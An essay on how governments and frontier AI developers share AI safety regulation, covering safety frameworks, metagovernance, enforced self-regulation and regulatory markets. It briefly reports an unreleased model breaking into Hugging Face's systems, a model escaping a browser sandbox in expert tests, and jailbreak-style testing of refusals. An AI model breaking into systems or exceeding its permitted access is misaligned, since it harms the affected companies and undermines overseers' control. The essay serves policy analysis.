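# Can governments set baseline rules while developers self-regulate AI safety?

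## Safety frameworks and the idea of governing self-governing actors

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which severe risks it tests its models for, how capable a model must become before the company has to act, and what the company will then do. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began publishing these documents in 2023, before any law required them to. California now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the European Union has a code of practice that covers much of the same material. Companies still choose most of what their frameworks contain. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most risk management in the industry as voluntary, with "a few jurisdictions" turning some practices into legal requirements.

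That sequence leaves open who should do what. A state can leave safety to the developers, write the safety rules itself, or set some basic terms and let the developers decide the rest. Scholars of public administration have long studied a general form of this problem under the name "network governance", in fields as different as health care and chemical safety. They ask whether actors who govern themselves need terms from the state, and whether such terms work better than orders.

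### What a framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, originated the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document". At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later.

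By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six companies that had made the Seoul promise had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. By the summer of 2026, five of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had published or updated fuller frameworks, while DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (Zhipu's new name) still had none. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, urged Mistral to publish a full framework.

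The core of a framework is a rule that if a test shows a model can do X, the company does Y. The most common risk domains are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up everything else. For each domain, the company describes a capability threshold, the evaluations used to check whether a model has reached it, and the safeguards required if it has. Some safeguards limit what users can get out of the model, and others protect it from theft.

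METR found that all twelve frameworks describe deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a way of updating the document. Eleven cover model theft. Only nine define capability thresholds, and nine state conditions for halting a release. Eight state conditions for halting development, and the other four do not.

The frameworks also differ in kind, so an outsider learns rather little from the fact that a company has one. Cohere's deals largely with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. xAI uses numerical thresholds and will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because it considers the science too young for anything firmer.

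### One threshold, from test to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the best example to examine in detail because a model crossed one of its highest thresholds in 2026. The framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

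In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them (such flaws are known as zero-days).
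- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI also needs adequate safeguards during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified what would count as adequate at that level.

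The procedure begins with automated tests, for which OpenAI sets warning levels in advance. Staff run them on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper study. The group then assesses a second report, on the safeguards. It can only make recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision under the oversight of a board committee.

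In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model in development, and paused Astra work that did not meet tighter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on an existing benchmark of exploit writing, but OpenAI worried that the test material had leaked into the model's training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component. While working through them, Astra discovered and used two zero-days, or previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine.

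OpenAI also tested Astra's safeguards with a set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which still leaves about one in twelve for classifiers and monitoring to catch. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, judged the remaining risk low enough, and released the model on 3 September, the date of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

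Under this mechanism, test results delayed a valuable product. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, designed the tests, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient. It planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate Astra before release, but the framework gives them no vote.

The 2025 framework contained no standard for Critical safeguards, because OpenAI expected to write one before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said on 18 August, when Astra was already under suspicion, that it was rewriting the document. OpenAI was thus working out the requirements for Critical models in the same weeks that it was preparing one for release.

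Whether OpenAI halted "further development" in the meantime depends on how one reads the phrase. It stopped some frontier training for two weeks, after another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and then went on with smaller-scale work under stricter controls. This can be read as a company assessing itself, or as the only possible order of events, since nobody outside OpenAI knew enough about Astra to write the standard earlier. Much of the disagreement over regulation depends on which reading people find more natural.

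### Governance networks

A governance network is a lasting set of actors who depend on one another, remain autonomous, and negotiate common rules. It differs in three respects from a market and from a hierarchy, such as a ministry and the bodies under it.

Hierarchies, markets and networks differ in three ways. The first is the relationship between the actors. A hierarchy has a single centre. A market has no centre, and its buyers and sellers can walk away from any particular partner. A network has many centres, and its members need each other to get a result. The second is how decisions are made. A state decides what the right outcome is and pursues it, buyers and sellers in a market follow the rules of exchange and accept whatever results, and the members of a network bargain. The third is why people comply. They obey a hierarchy because it can punish them, and they follow market pressures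 because they would otherwise lose money. Members of a network comply out of trust and a sense of obligation, which over time develop into rules that they make themselves. In global chemical safety, for example, networks that formed around international organisations developed rules that many national legislatures later adopted.

Frontier AI has some features of such a network. OpenAI says its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Google DeepMind and Magic both draw on work by the research institute RAND for their security measures. METR, which proposed the idea of a framework, also offers developers model drafts, as its *Published company policies* shows. In November 2026, METR became one of four embedded assessors at OpenAI, alongside Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.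 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for the scope of their work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, which are roughly a written form of negotiation in a network. Government institutes also take part. The UK's AI Security Institute took part in the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the report's reviewers.

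The resemblance is weaker in the rules themselves. The developers have borrowed from one another but have not agreed on a common threshold, and each can rewrite its own framework alone. Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by November 2026. The developers are also rivals, and their frameworks reflect this. OpenAI's allows the company to lower its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind recommends a very high level of security for models that could fully automate its AI research, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, some of them citing competitors.

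Evaluators are hardly equal members of the network. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company decides when a release warrants outside testers. A government also differs from other members because it can stop bargaining and legislate. Political scientists call the effect of the threat of legislation on the bargaining the "shadow of hierarchy."

Like a network, frontier AI has many centres and some negotiation, but developers still behave much like firms in a market when compliance is costly. Findings about mature networks may therefore not fully apply to them.

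### One duty, written three ways

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards, so nearly every framework covers their theft. The duty to prevent this theft can take quite different legal forms.

xAI states that its security is sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. Meta promises to protect models at its critical level as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Each company wrote its own promise, choosing which attacker to consider and how much effort to make, and each can revise that promise at short notice.

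With a baseline rule, the state sets what self-regulating actors must decide, what they must disclose and what limits they must stay within, and leaves the rest to them. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it secures unreleased model weights against tampering or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The statute does not specify particular attackers or techniques, but a developer violates it by omitting the description or failing to follow it. Companies have begun to separate legal compliance from their own safety policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document explaining how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including practices that go beyond the law.

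A direct command tells a company what it must or may not do. No government appears to have issued one on model weights, but a hypothetical one might read: *a developer shall keep the weights of any model above a given size encrypted, on machines with a physical cap on outgoing data, in a building that the ministry has inspected.* A company that used a better method instead would still be in breach. Governments have issued other kinds of commands on AI. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its release, under an export-control directive that cited national security.

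These are points on a scale, with many options between them. The EU code is already stricter than the Californian statute because its signatories must do more than describe their security. They commit to security that keeps the risk from theft acceptable, judged partly by risk tiers they define themselves. A stricter rule could specify an attacker that companies must defend against, such as a foreign intelligence service, and let them choose how. An even stricter rule could require a regulator to approve each company's security plan before it takes effect.

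Positions on the scale differ in who decides, which is separate from how demanding the duty is. Anthropic's 2025 policy was voluntary but much more demanding than California's single clause. It listed the groups the company's security had to withstand, from criminal gangs to its own employees, and called for independent testing by expert attackers.

There are three positions on where the law should fall on this scale. The first is that the state should set baseline rules and let developers fill in the details. This is a form of what political scientists call metagovernance, which means steering networks that otherwise govern themselves. The second is that developers can govern themselves without any rules from the state. The third is that government should write the safety standards itself and enforce them.

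The economic transition from central planning to markets in Eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union and China is a very large historical case of states giving up direct control. Under planning, officials told a factory what to make, how much and for whom. Reformers withdrew those orders, at different speeds and in different sequences, and had to work out which rules on property, contract and competition the factories needed once they were making their own decisions.

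## The case for baseline rules that developers fill in

Developers know the most about how their models behave, but only governments can make them do something that costs them money. The case for baseline rules is that safety needs both this knowledge and this power, so the state should set the basic terms and leave developers to fill them in. Political scientists reached this position by studying networks, and scholars of business regulation reached a similar one by studying how inspectors deal with firms. A recent proposal for AI would give much of the work to licensed private regulators.

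### Steering without commanding

Jessop (2002), in *Governance and Metagovernance*, observes that every way of coordinating people fails. Markets waste resources, states miss their own goals, and networks talk without acting or misunderstand what they are trying to govern. Someone therefore has to keep adjusting the mix of the three, which Jessop calls metagovernance. He gives most of this job to the state, which provides the ground rules, brings the parties together and acts as a "court of appeal" for their disputes. It also strengthens weaker parties and takes political responsibility when governance fails.

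Fotel, Sørensen and Torfing (2008), in *Measuring the Democratic Anchorage of Governance Networks*, argue that it backfires when a state gives orders to actors who are supposed to govern themselves. Commands, narrow targets and tough sanctions, they argue, provoke resistance and encourage the members of a network to play safe. They also cite the German sociologist Renate Mayntz's point that top-down steering damages a network's capacity to regulate itself.

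OpenAI's decision to replace an old benchmark when it tested Astra suggests how this could happen in AI. If a statute had named the old benchmark, OpenAI could have met its legal duty by reporting a number it did not trust, and would have had less reason to pay for a better benchmark.

Fotel and her co-authors list four tools a state can use without giving orders. The state uses two of them from a distance (hands-off), and uses the other two by having officials deal with the network directly (hands-on). Sørensen and Torfing (2017) use the same four under slightly different names in *Metagoverning Collaborative Innovation in Governance Networks*, and each tool has a counterpart in AI.

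| Tool | What the state does | Distance | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Sets the goals, the legal basis, the funding and the story that the network tells about itself | Hands-off | California's list of what a safety framework must describe |
| Network design | Creates the arena and decides who takes part and under which procedures | Hands-off | The AI Seoul Summit, where companies promised to publish frameworks |
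| Facilitation | Mediates, supplies resources and makes cooperation cheaper | Hands-on | A 2023 US executive order on guidance and test beds for evaluations |
| Participation | Joins the work and pushes for its own aims | Hands-on | The UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluates models |

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) provides the two hands-on examples. Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in the rules they discuss. The executive order directed NIST, the US standards agency, to write guidance for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. It also directed the Energy Department to build evaluation tools. The Trump administration rescinded the order in January 2025.

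None of these tools works well alone. From the 1980s, many governments adopted reforms called New Public Management, which turned public services over to contractors and semi-independent agencies and steered them by targets. Fotel and colleagues treat this as a long, disappointing trial of purely hands-off steering. Agencies gamed the incentives and neglected whatever nobody measured, and professional standards weakened. If the comparison holds, a statute that only lists what a safety framework must contain will mostly produce documents with the required contents. Officials who also test the models have a better chance of noticing when a company no longer does what its document says.

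Sørensen and Torfing warn that members of a network lose motivation when the state controls it too tightly, and that the network drifts away from public goals when the state controls it too loosely. Fotel and her co-authors admit that nobody can say precisely where too little control becomes too much. This makes the theory hard to test, because critics can blame any failure on either one.

### The threat behind the bargain

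Companies could ignore this gentle steering if the state had no harsher option. Jessop answers with a phrase from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who wrote that such negotiation happens "in the shadow of hierarchy". Torfing and Sørensen (2014), in *The European Debate on Governance by Networks*, trace much of the surrounding research to Mayntz's institute in Cologne and Adrienne Héritier's group in Bielefeld, which both stressed the limits of hierarchies and of markets. Héritier later studied when the threat of an unwelcome law makes private actors change their conduct.

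The mechanism has four steps:

1. Legislators let it be known that they will pass a law unless developers deal with some risk, such as the theft of model weights.
2. Developers expect the law to cost them more than a standard of their own, because they know their systems and can choose the cheapest way to protect them.
3. They adopt a standard in the hope of heading off the law.
4. Legislators hold back for as long as the developers keep to the standard, and could still act if they stop.

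Step 3 is a calculation. Let c be the cost to a developer of keeping the standard, and L the cost that legislation would add. If the developer defects, legislation follows with probability p₁, and the developer's expected cost is p₁ × L. If it complies, the probability is only p₀, and its expected cost is c + p₀ × L. Complying is therefore cheaper when

c < (p₁ − p₀) × L

The part in brackets is how much the developer's own conduct changes the odds. The incentive disappears easily. Suppose, for illustration, the standard costs $30 million and legislation would cost $200 million.

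| Illustrative case | p₁ (defects) | p₀ (complies) | Expected saving from complying | Worth $30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct strongly affects the odds | 50% | 20% | $60 million | Yes |
| Legislation is certain | 100% | 100% | $0 | No |
| Legislation is impossible | 0% | 0% | $0 | No |
| One developer among five | 50% | 44% | $12 million | No |

The threat of a law gives developers an incentive to regulate themselves only if the law might pass and their good conduct could prevent it. Legislators have to maintain both conditions, which is difficult because elections and lobbying also change the law's chances of passing, regardless of how developers behave.

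The result for a law that is certain to pass assumes that the law will cost the same whatever developers do. Suppose instead that good conduct leads to a milder law, which costs $150 million rather than $200 million. A developer then saves $50 million by spending $30 million, even though the law is sure to pass. A company that expects regulation may adopt a standard as a kind of first draft of the law.

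The case of five developers is closest to frontier AI. Suppose each developer that complies lowers the chance of legislation by six percentage points, from 50% if none does to 20% if all five do. If all comply, each bears an expected cost of $70 million, compared with $100 million if all defect. But a developer that defects while the other four comply faces a 26% chance of legislation and an expected cost of $52 million, so each would rather leave compliance to the others. Competition makes this worse, because the cost of complying, c, also includes the loss of any customers who leave for a less careful rival.

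A baseline rule punishes each developer for its own breach. A developer then has reason to keep its standard if c < q × F, where F is the penalty and q is the chance that the state detects the breach and punishes it. With a penalty of $100 million and a 40% chance of punishment, a developer expects to lose $40 million by dropping a standard that costs $30 million, whatever its rivals do. If the chance is only 20%, the expected loss is $20 million, so the rule fails to deter it. The rule removes the free-rider problem, but the state must now detect breaches, which it can do only if it knows where to look.

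The mechanism also needs a state that companies take seriously. Torfing and Sørensen attribute the growth of network governance in Western Europe partly to strong and legitimate states that could stop business interests from capturing the networks. Baseline rules depend on a state that can end the negotiations and legislate. Jessop describes the state in a network as at best "first among equals", which is hard to reconcile with this shadow of hierarchy, because a mere equal lacks that power.

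### Private rules with public penalties

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave this threat a legal form in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under what they call enforced self-regulation, a company writes rules that fit its own operations and submits them to a regulator, who approves them or sends them back. The company's compliance staff then monitor whether it follows the rules, and violations are against the law.

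California's statute partly takes this approach by binding developers to their own frameworks. But no official has to approve the text, so a cautious company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Requiring approval would help prevent this if the official could tell a weak promise from a strong one. Hadfield and Clark group this approach with management-based regulation, which requires companies to analyse their own risks and plan for them. They note that either the government or a private certifier can give approval.

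Ayres and Braithwaite arrange the regulator's sanctions in an enforcement pyramid. Persuasion is the wide base, because the regulator should use it most. The next levels are warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties and licence suspension, and the narrow top is licence revocation. An inspector starts at the bottom, moves up if the company refuses to cooperate and moves down if it reforms. Elinor Ostrom found similar graduated penalties in communities that manage fisheries and pastures themselves.

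The intermediate steps make the threat believable. A regulator whose only penalty is closing a company will rarely use it, and companies know this. A regulator that can start with a modest fine is more likely to act, and each step makes the next one easier to imagine. Ayres and Braithwaite apply the same reasoning to whole industries. The state first offers self-regulation. If the industry abuses the offer, the state moves to enforced self-regulation and eventually to direct commands.

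The pyramid works less well when the regulator may not get a second chance. A factory that pollutes a river can pay a fine and install a filter, but a developer cannot recover model weights once thieves have copied them. Defenders can reply that most breaches will be procedural, such as a skipped evaluation or a late report, and that a regulator can escalate in response to these long before a disaster. I find no flaw in the logic, but escalating early helps only if such breaches predict the harm.

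The severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid also matter. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 rested on national security grounds, so other developers probably learned little from it about what conduct would help them avoid the same treatment.

### A market in regulators

Enforced self-regulation needs officials who understand each developer's rules well enough to approve them. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can hire enough such officials. They argue that legislators and agencies cannot turn public aims into technical requirements as fast as AI changes, a problem they call a "technical deficit". Companies and industry standards bodies fill the gap, which creates a "democratic deficit" because private actors then decide how much risk the public will bear.

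China, which Hadfield and Clark discuss, is a partial counterexample. A Chinese standard requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. A government can evidently write precise requirements quickly, but it is still unknown whether these requirements make the systems any better.

Under their alternative, the government would set the goals and private regulators would find ways of reaching them:

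1. The government states an outcome, either as a number or as a principle.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve it.
3. Every developer must hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The regulator turns the outcome into tests and requirements, monitors the developer and penalises breaches.
5. The government audits the results and suspends or revokes the licences of regulators that fall short.

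The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but could not legitimately compete on leniency, because the licence sets the outcome they must achieve. Hadfield and Clark hope the fees would attract investors and engineers to develop ways of testing and controlling models, which public agencies rarely have the money or freedom to do. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so one contract might give a company access to both Canada and Japan even if the two governments had set different targets.

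In the most detailed example, which concerns biological weapons, the government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group licenses companies whose tests justify "high confidence" that skilled attackers could not use a model to help non-state actors produce dangerous toxins. The group starts with this principle and adds more specific requirements as it learns. Nonprofit testers such as METR and Apollo Research would have to raise money and compete for business.

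Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, restates the proposal with a clearer target. Under it, a model should not raise the risk that a non-state actor develops a bioweapon above the risk from existing non-AI tools. A developer in good standing with its regulator would be in good standing with the government.

Hadfield compares the scheme with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American securities brokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve those rules, so there is already a precedent for private regulation under public supervision. Hadfield notes that some critics think FINRA has become too much like a government agency. FINRA also has no competitors, so it provides no evidence about competition between regulators, which is the newest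 part of her proposal and is supposed to produce better technology.

### Few customers and rare disasters

Hadfield and Clark concede that a competitive market for regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. Frontier AI has more developers than that, though not many more. If ten developers divided their business equally among five regulators, each regulator would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left, so it would have a strong reason to keep both happy.

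Hadfield and Clark take this risk seriously and give two examples from other industries in which public authorities delegated checks and then failed to supervise those doing them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their errors. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on the company to certify its own systems and had too little money to supervise it properly.

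Hadfield replies that a lenient regulator might win a few more clients, but would lose all of them if the government revoked its licence. She thinks industry is probably no more likely to capture these regulators than public ones, who face lobbying and hope for jobs at the companies they oversee. Her argument is plausible where there are many regulators. If there are only three or four, they will know that the government would hesitate to close one and leave several major developers without a regulator.

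A more serious problem is that regulators are hard to judge by outcomes when the harms are rare and severe. Some of Hadfield's examples, such as the accident rate of self-driving cars, are easy to measure. But nobody can compare two regulators by counting the biological attacks that their clients' models made possible, because even one would be a disaster. The expert group would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires much of the technical judgement that governments supposedly lack. Regulatory markets therefore look most promising for frequent, measurable harms. For the rare and severe harms that safety frameworks address, they are closer to an ordinary licensing scheme with an additional layer.

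### What a distant state can know

Baseline rules depend on the state knowing enough to set sensible terms and notice when companies break them. Jessop credits the state with a "relative monopoly" of organisational intelligence, which it uses to shape what everyone else expects. In frontier AI, the position is nearly the reverse. Hadfield points out that private companies hold most knowledge of how advanced models work and protect it as trade secrets. A government laboratory can buy a car and crash-test it, but it cannot easily rebuild a frontier model. If it tests one through the public interface, it may not learn that the developer has since changed the model.

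Delegation could make this worse. Officials learn by doing evaluations, and those who only read other people's may lose the ability to tell good evaluations from bad. Hadfield and Clark accept that their scheme would still require governments to hire technical experts, though they expect the task to be smaller. A government might supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. That advantage largely disappears at the frontier, where there are about as many developers as there would be regulators.

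Sørensen and Torfing, drawing on the political scientist Christopher Hood, write that anyone who wants to steer a network needs a central position in it, authority, money and the organisational capacity to follow what is going on. Public bodies usually have all four, but private actors can have some and may take over the steering. In frontier AI, the state's clearest advantage is authority. METR had no authority when it originated the idea of safety frameworks, but developers still adopted the idea.

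Hadfield's remedy is a national registry of frontier models, which she first proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. Developers would confidentially disclose to the government each model's size, the computing power and data they had used, the tests they had run, and what they knew about its capabilities and risks, but they would not have to pass any test. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration.

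This is about as light as a baseline rule can be, and it would give officials information from all developers, which no single company has. To check what they read, officials would also need staff who can run their own evaluations, as the UK's institute does, and enough access to the models to make the results meaningful.

### When the steering itself fails

Jessop concludes from his own theory that if every form of governance fails, metagovernance must fail too. In a later work, *Governance failure, metagovernance failure, pedagogy failure*, he adds that there is no neutral standpoint from which anyone can identify the conditions for success beyond dispute.

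States that have promised to keep their distance tend to step in when there is unrest or when doing so is politically useful. Jessop mentions a report to the British cabinet on inner-city policy that the minister Michael Heseltine titled *It Took a Riot*. Hadfield and Clark fear that legislators might similarly step in after an AI accident and start dictating technical details. Developers who expected this would have less reason to cooperate with a private regulator.

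Several authorities may also try to steer developers at once. Sørensen and Torfing note that such metagovernors can contradict one another when they operate at different levels. Frontier developers already answer to California, the European Union and the US federal government.

Steering can also be unfair without being obvious. *Metagoverning collaborative networks* (2024) argues that a state's interventions should be judged by their cumulative effect, since many small ones can add up to substantial power. That power can help weaker participants make informed decisions, or it can favour some interests and push others aside. A computing-power threshold, a reporting form and a seat on an expert group may each look like a technicality, but together they could suit the companies that helped to design them.

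In response, Jessop recommends that governments expect failure, review their results regularly, and keep a varied set of tools so that they can switch when one stops working. He takes the idea of varied tools from cybernetics, where the law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs as many responses as there are significant kinds of disturbance. He would still put self-organisation at the centre, with markets and the state in support.

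This argument only partly succeeds as a defence of baseline rules, because the advice to expect failure applies equally to direct commands. But the point about variety is a reason for a state to keep its other options after it passes a framework law. It will need another way to intervene if developers write poor frameworks or an evaluator is lax.

### Who the network answers to

Even a well-steered network may lack democratic legitimacy. According to *Making Governance Networks Effective and Democratic Through Metagovernance*, networks can make public decisions less transparent and accountable. Torfing and Sørensen, in *The Democratizing Impact of Governance Networks Version 3.0*, concede that governments turned to networks to become more effective, not specifically to strengthen democracy.

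Fotel and colleagues propose a test, which they applied to a cross-border forum involved in the decision to build a bridge between Denmark and Germany. A network is democratically anchored to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- Elected politicians know about it, take responsibility for steering it and have clear aims.
- The groups that its members claim to represent accept them as representatives and can criticise them.
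- The wider public can see what it does, question it and get a response.
- Its members follow democratic rules when they deal with one another.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others. The first is partly met, because elected politicians in California have set some terms. Published frameworks give outsiders something to criticise, but Fotel's group also want accounts that lay people can understand and a network that changes course when criticism is valid. Representation is the condition least well met. A developer can speak for its owners and perhaps its customers, but people who might suffer from a cyberattack or an epidemic have no obvious representative when a company decides which risks are acceptable.

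Supporters of networks fairly reply that elected government also falls short of its ideal. Fotel's group point out that voters have only weak control over politicians, who in turn have limited control over officials. Torfing and Sørensen add that networks can let the people most affected by a decision take part in it between elections. Both arguments support opening the network to more people rather than leaving it as it is.

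Under Hadfield's proposals, the government would set the outcome, so an elected body could decide how much biological risk is tolerable instead of leaving that choice to the developer alone. But an appointed expert group would still decide what "high confidence" means, and the state, but not the public, would have access to her registry. She argues that legislators can pass separate transparency rules. Unless they do, citizens would have to trust officials to read the disclosures properly, with little means of checking.

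## The case that developers can govern themselves without state-set terms

If officials know too little about frontier models to set good terms, it might be better for them to set none. Developers and other people who know the technology would then make the basic rules. Political scientists call this "governing without government", and Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize in economics largely for showing that some communities can govern themselves this way.

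The British political scientist Rhodes (2017), in *Network Governance and the Differentiated Polity*, traces his account to work in the 1970s on how local councils dealt with ministries. He argued that every organisation depends on others for resources and trades with them under rules that all sides understand. An organisation gains power over another when it alone can supply what the other needs. By that measure, frontier developers have considerable power over a government that wants to understand their models.

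In a 1996 article on governing without government, he used the word "governance" for self-organising networks of this kind. But he thought that networks complement markets and hierarchies, and the British networks he studied included government departments. The phrase "governing without government" therefore overstates his theory, in which government was usually a member of the network but could not simply give orders.

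### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom's account is easier to test. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied communities that shared pastures, fisheries or irrigation canals, and compared those that had succeeded for generations with those that had failed. She identified eight design principles behind the lasting arrangements, and frontier developers meet some of them better than others.

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Frontier developers are few and easy to name, but a newcomer needs nobody's permission to become one, and some existing developers have no safety framework.
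2. The rules suit local conditions. In the Swiss village of Törbel, farmers could send only as many cows to the common pasture as they could feed through the winter. Developers do well here, because each writes its framework around its own models.
3. Most of the people whom the rules bind can help to change them. Developers have no common rules to change.
4. Monitors check on the users and answer to them. Fishermen can see one another's boats, while a developer cannot see a rival's training run. Outside assessors fill part of this gap at companies that let them in.
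5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious breaches. Developers have no agreed penalties for one another, and OpenAI can even, within limits, answer a rival's lapse by lowering its own safeguards.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Irrigators in Valencia take theirs to a weekly water court. OpenAI has a procedure for disputes with its embedded assessors, but no body decides whether one developer has broken faith with the others.
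7. Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. Governments have let developers write frameworks, but cooperation among competitors is legally riskier.
8. In large systems, small groups sit inside larger ones, each with its own tasks. Developers have internal safety committees, and governments hold international summits, but no shared rules connect them.

The principle about local conditions is the only one that developers clearly meet. They have no common rules or penalties, which would turn a set of similar company policies into self-government.

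The seventh principle requires the state to recognise the group, which is awkward for anyone who wants no terms from the state. In the United States, antitrust law makes this a practical problem. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that developers who share safety information directly could face antitrust investigations, so they need an intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has begun to play this role. Antitrust lawyers would probably worry far more about an agreement to delay a product, or to punish a member that refused to, than about an exchange of test results. Self-governing developers would therefore need at least an assurance from the state that their cooperation is legal.

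Ostrom's cases also differ from frontier AI in who suffers when the rules fail. A fisherman who takes too much harms his own future catch and his neighbours', while a developer that releases an unsafe model may harm mostly strangers. Developers do share public confidence, since an accident at one company could turn customers and voters against them all. That gives them a reason to police one another, but a group can also protect its reputation by keeping incidents quiet.

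### What can replace the state's threat

Developers that cannot punish one another need some other reason to keep their promises. In rich democracies, that reason is usually the threat of legislation. Börzel (2010), in *Governance with/out Government*, describes the resulting paradox that people most need self-governance where the state is weak, but a weak state cannot make this threat. In a very strong state, however, officials can easily impose a rule and have little reason to negotiate, so she concludes that the threat works best at medium strength.

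A state can be weak in this sense without being poor or collapsing. *Dysfunctional Institutions, Social Trust, and Governance in Areas of Limited Statehood* (Börzel and Risse, 2015) applies the idea to any territory or policy area in which a government cannot enforce its decisions, including parts of Washington and Berlin. If Hadfield is right that private companies hold most of the knowledge about advanced models, frontier AI could be such an area even in the United States.

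The political scientists Börzel and Risse (2010) argued in *Governance without a state* that earlier research had overlooked substitutes for the state's threat, four of which Börzel discusses.

Fear of disorder can lead a company to provide a service because nobody else will. Multinationals in South Africa paid for HIV prevention and treatment when the government did not provide enough. This happens only if a company's profits depend on the missing service and the country is stable enough to operate in. The company may also limit the service to people close to it. The HIV programmes covered employees and their families, and companies extended them further only under outside pressure. Similarly, an AI developer has a selfish reason to protect its model weights from thieves, but less reason to pay for the defences of a hospital that its model makes easier to hack.

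Outside powers can threaten companies with regulation when the local state cannot. A mining company may behave better abroad because its home government or an international organisation is watching. The European Union already puts some pressure of this kind on American developers. But the threat still comes from a government, so these cases give little support to the idea that self-regulation can work without one.

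Market pressure can discipline a company with a brand to protect, if campaigners expose bad conduct and customers care. Some multinationals have imposed higher standards on their suppliers, or lobbied for stricter laws to keep competitors out. In AI, customers will readily punish a company whose chatbot leaks their files. They are much less likely to notice that a model has become slightly more useful to someone planning a biological attack.

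Community norms work through peers and neighbours. South African mining companies put pressure on one another because a single offender can depress share prices across the industry. Trust helps too. According to Börzel and Risse, Ostrom's experiments suggest that people who trust one another can manage shared resources without strong monitoring or sanctions. Researchers at rival AI companies may know and trust one another, but this does not bind the executives who set release dates. The political scientist Margaret Levi argues instead that people trust others to follow rules largely because the state enforces them.

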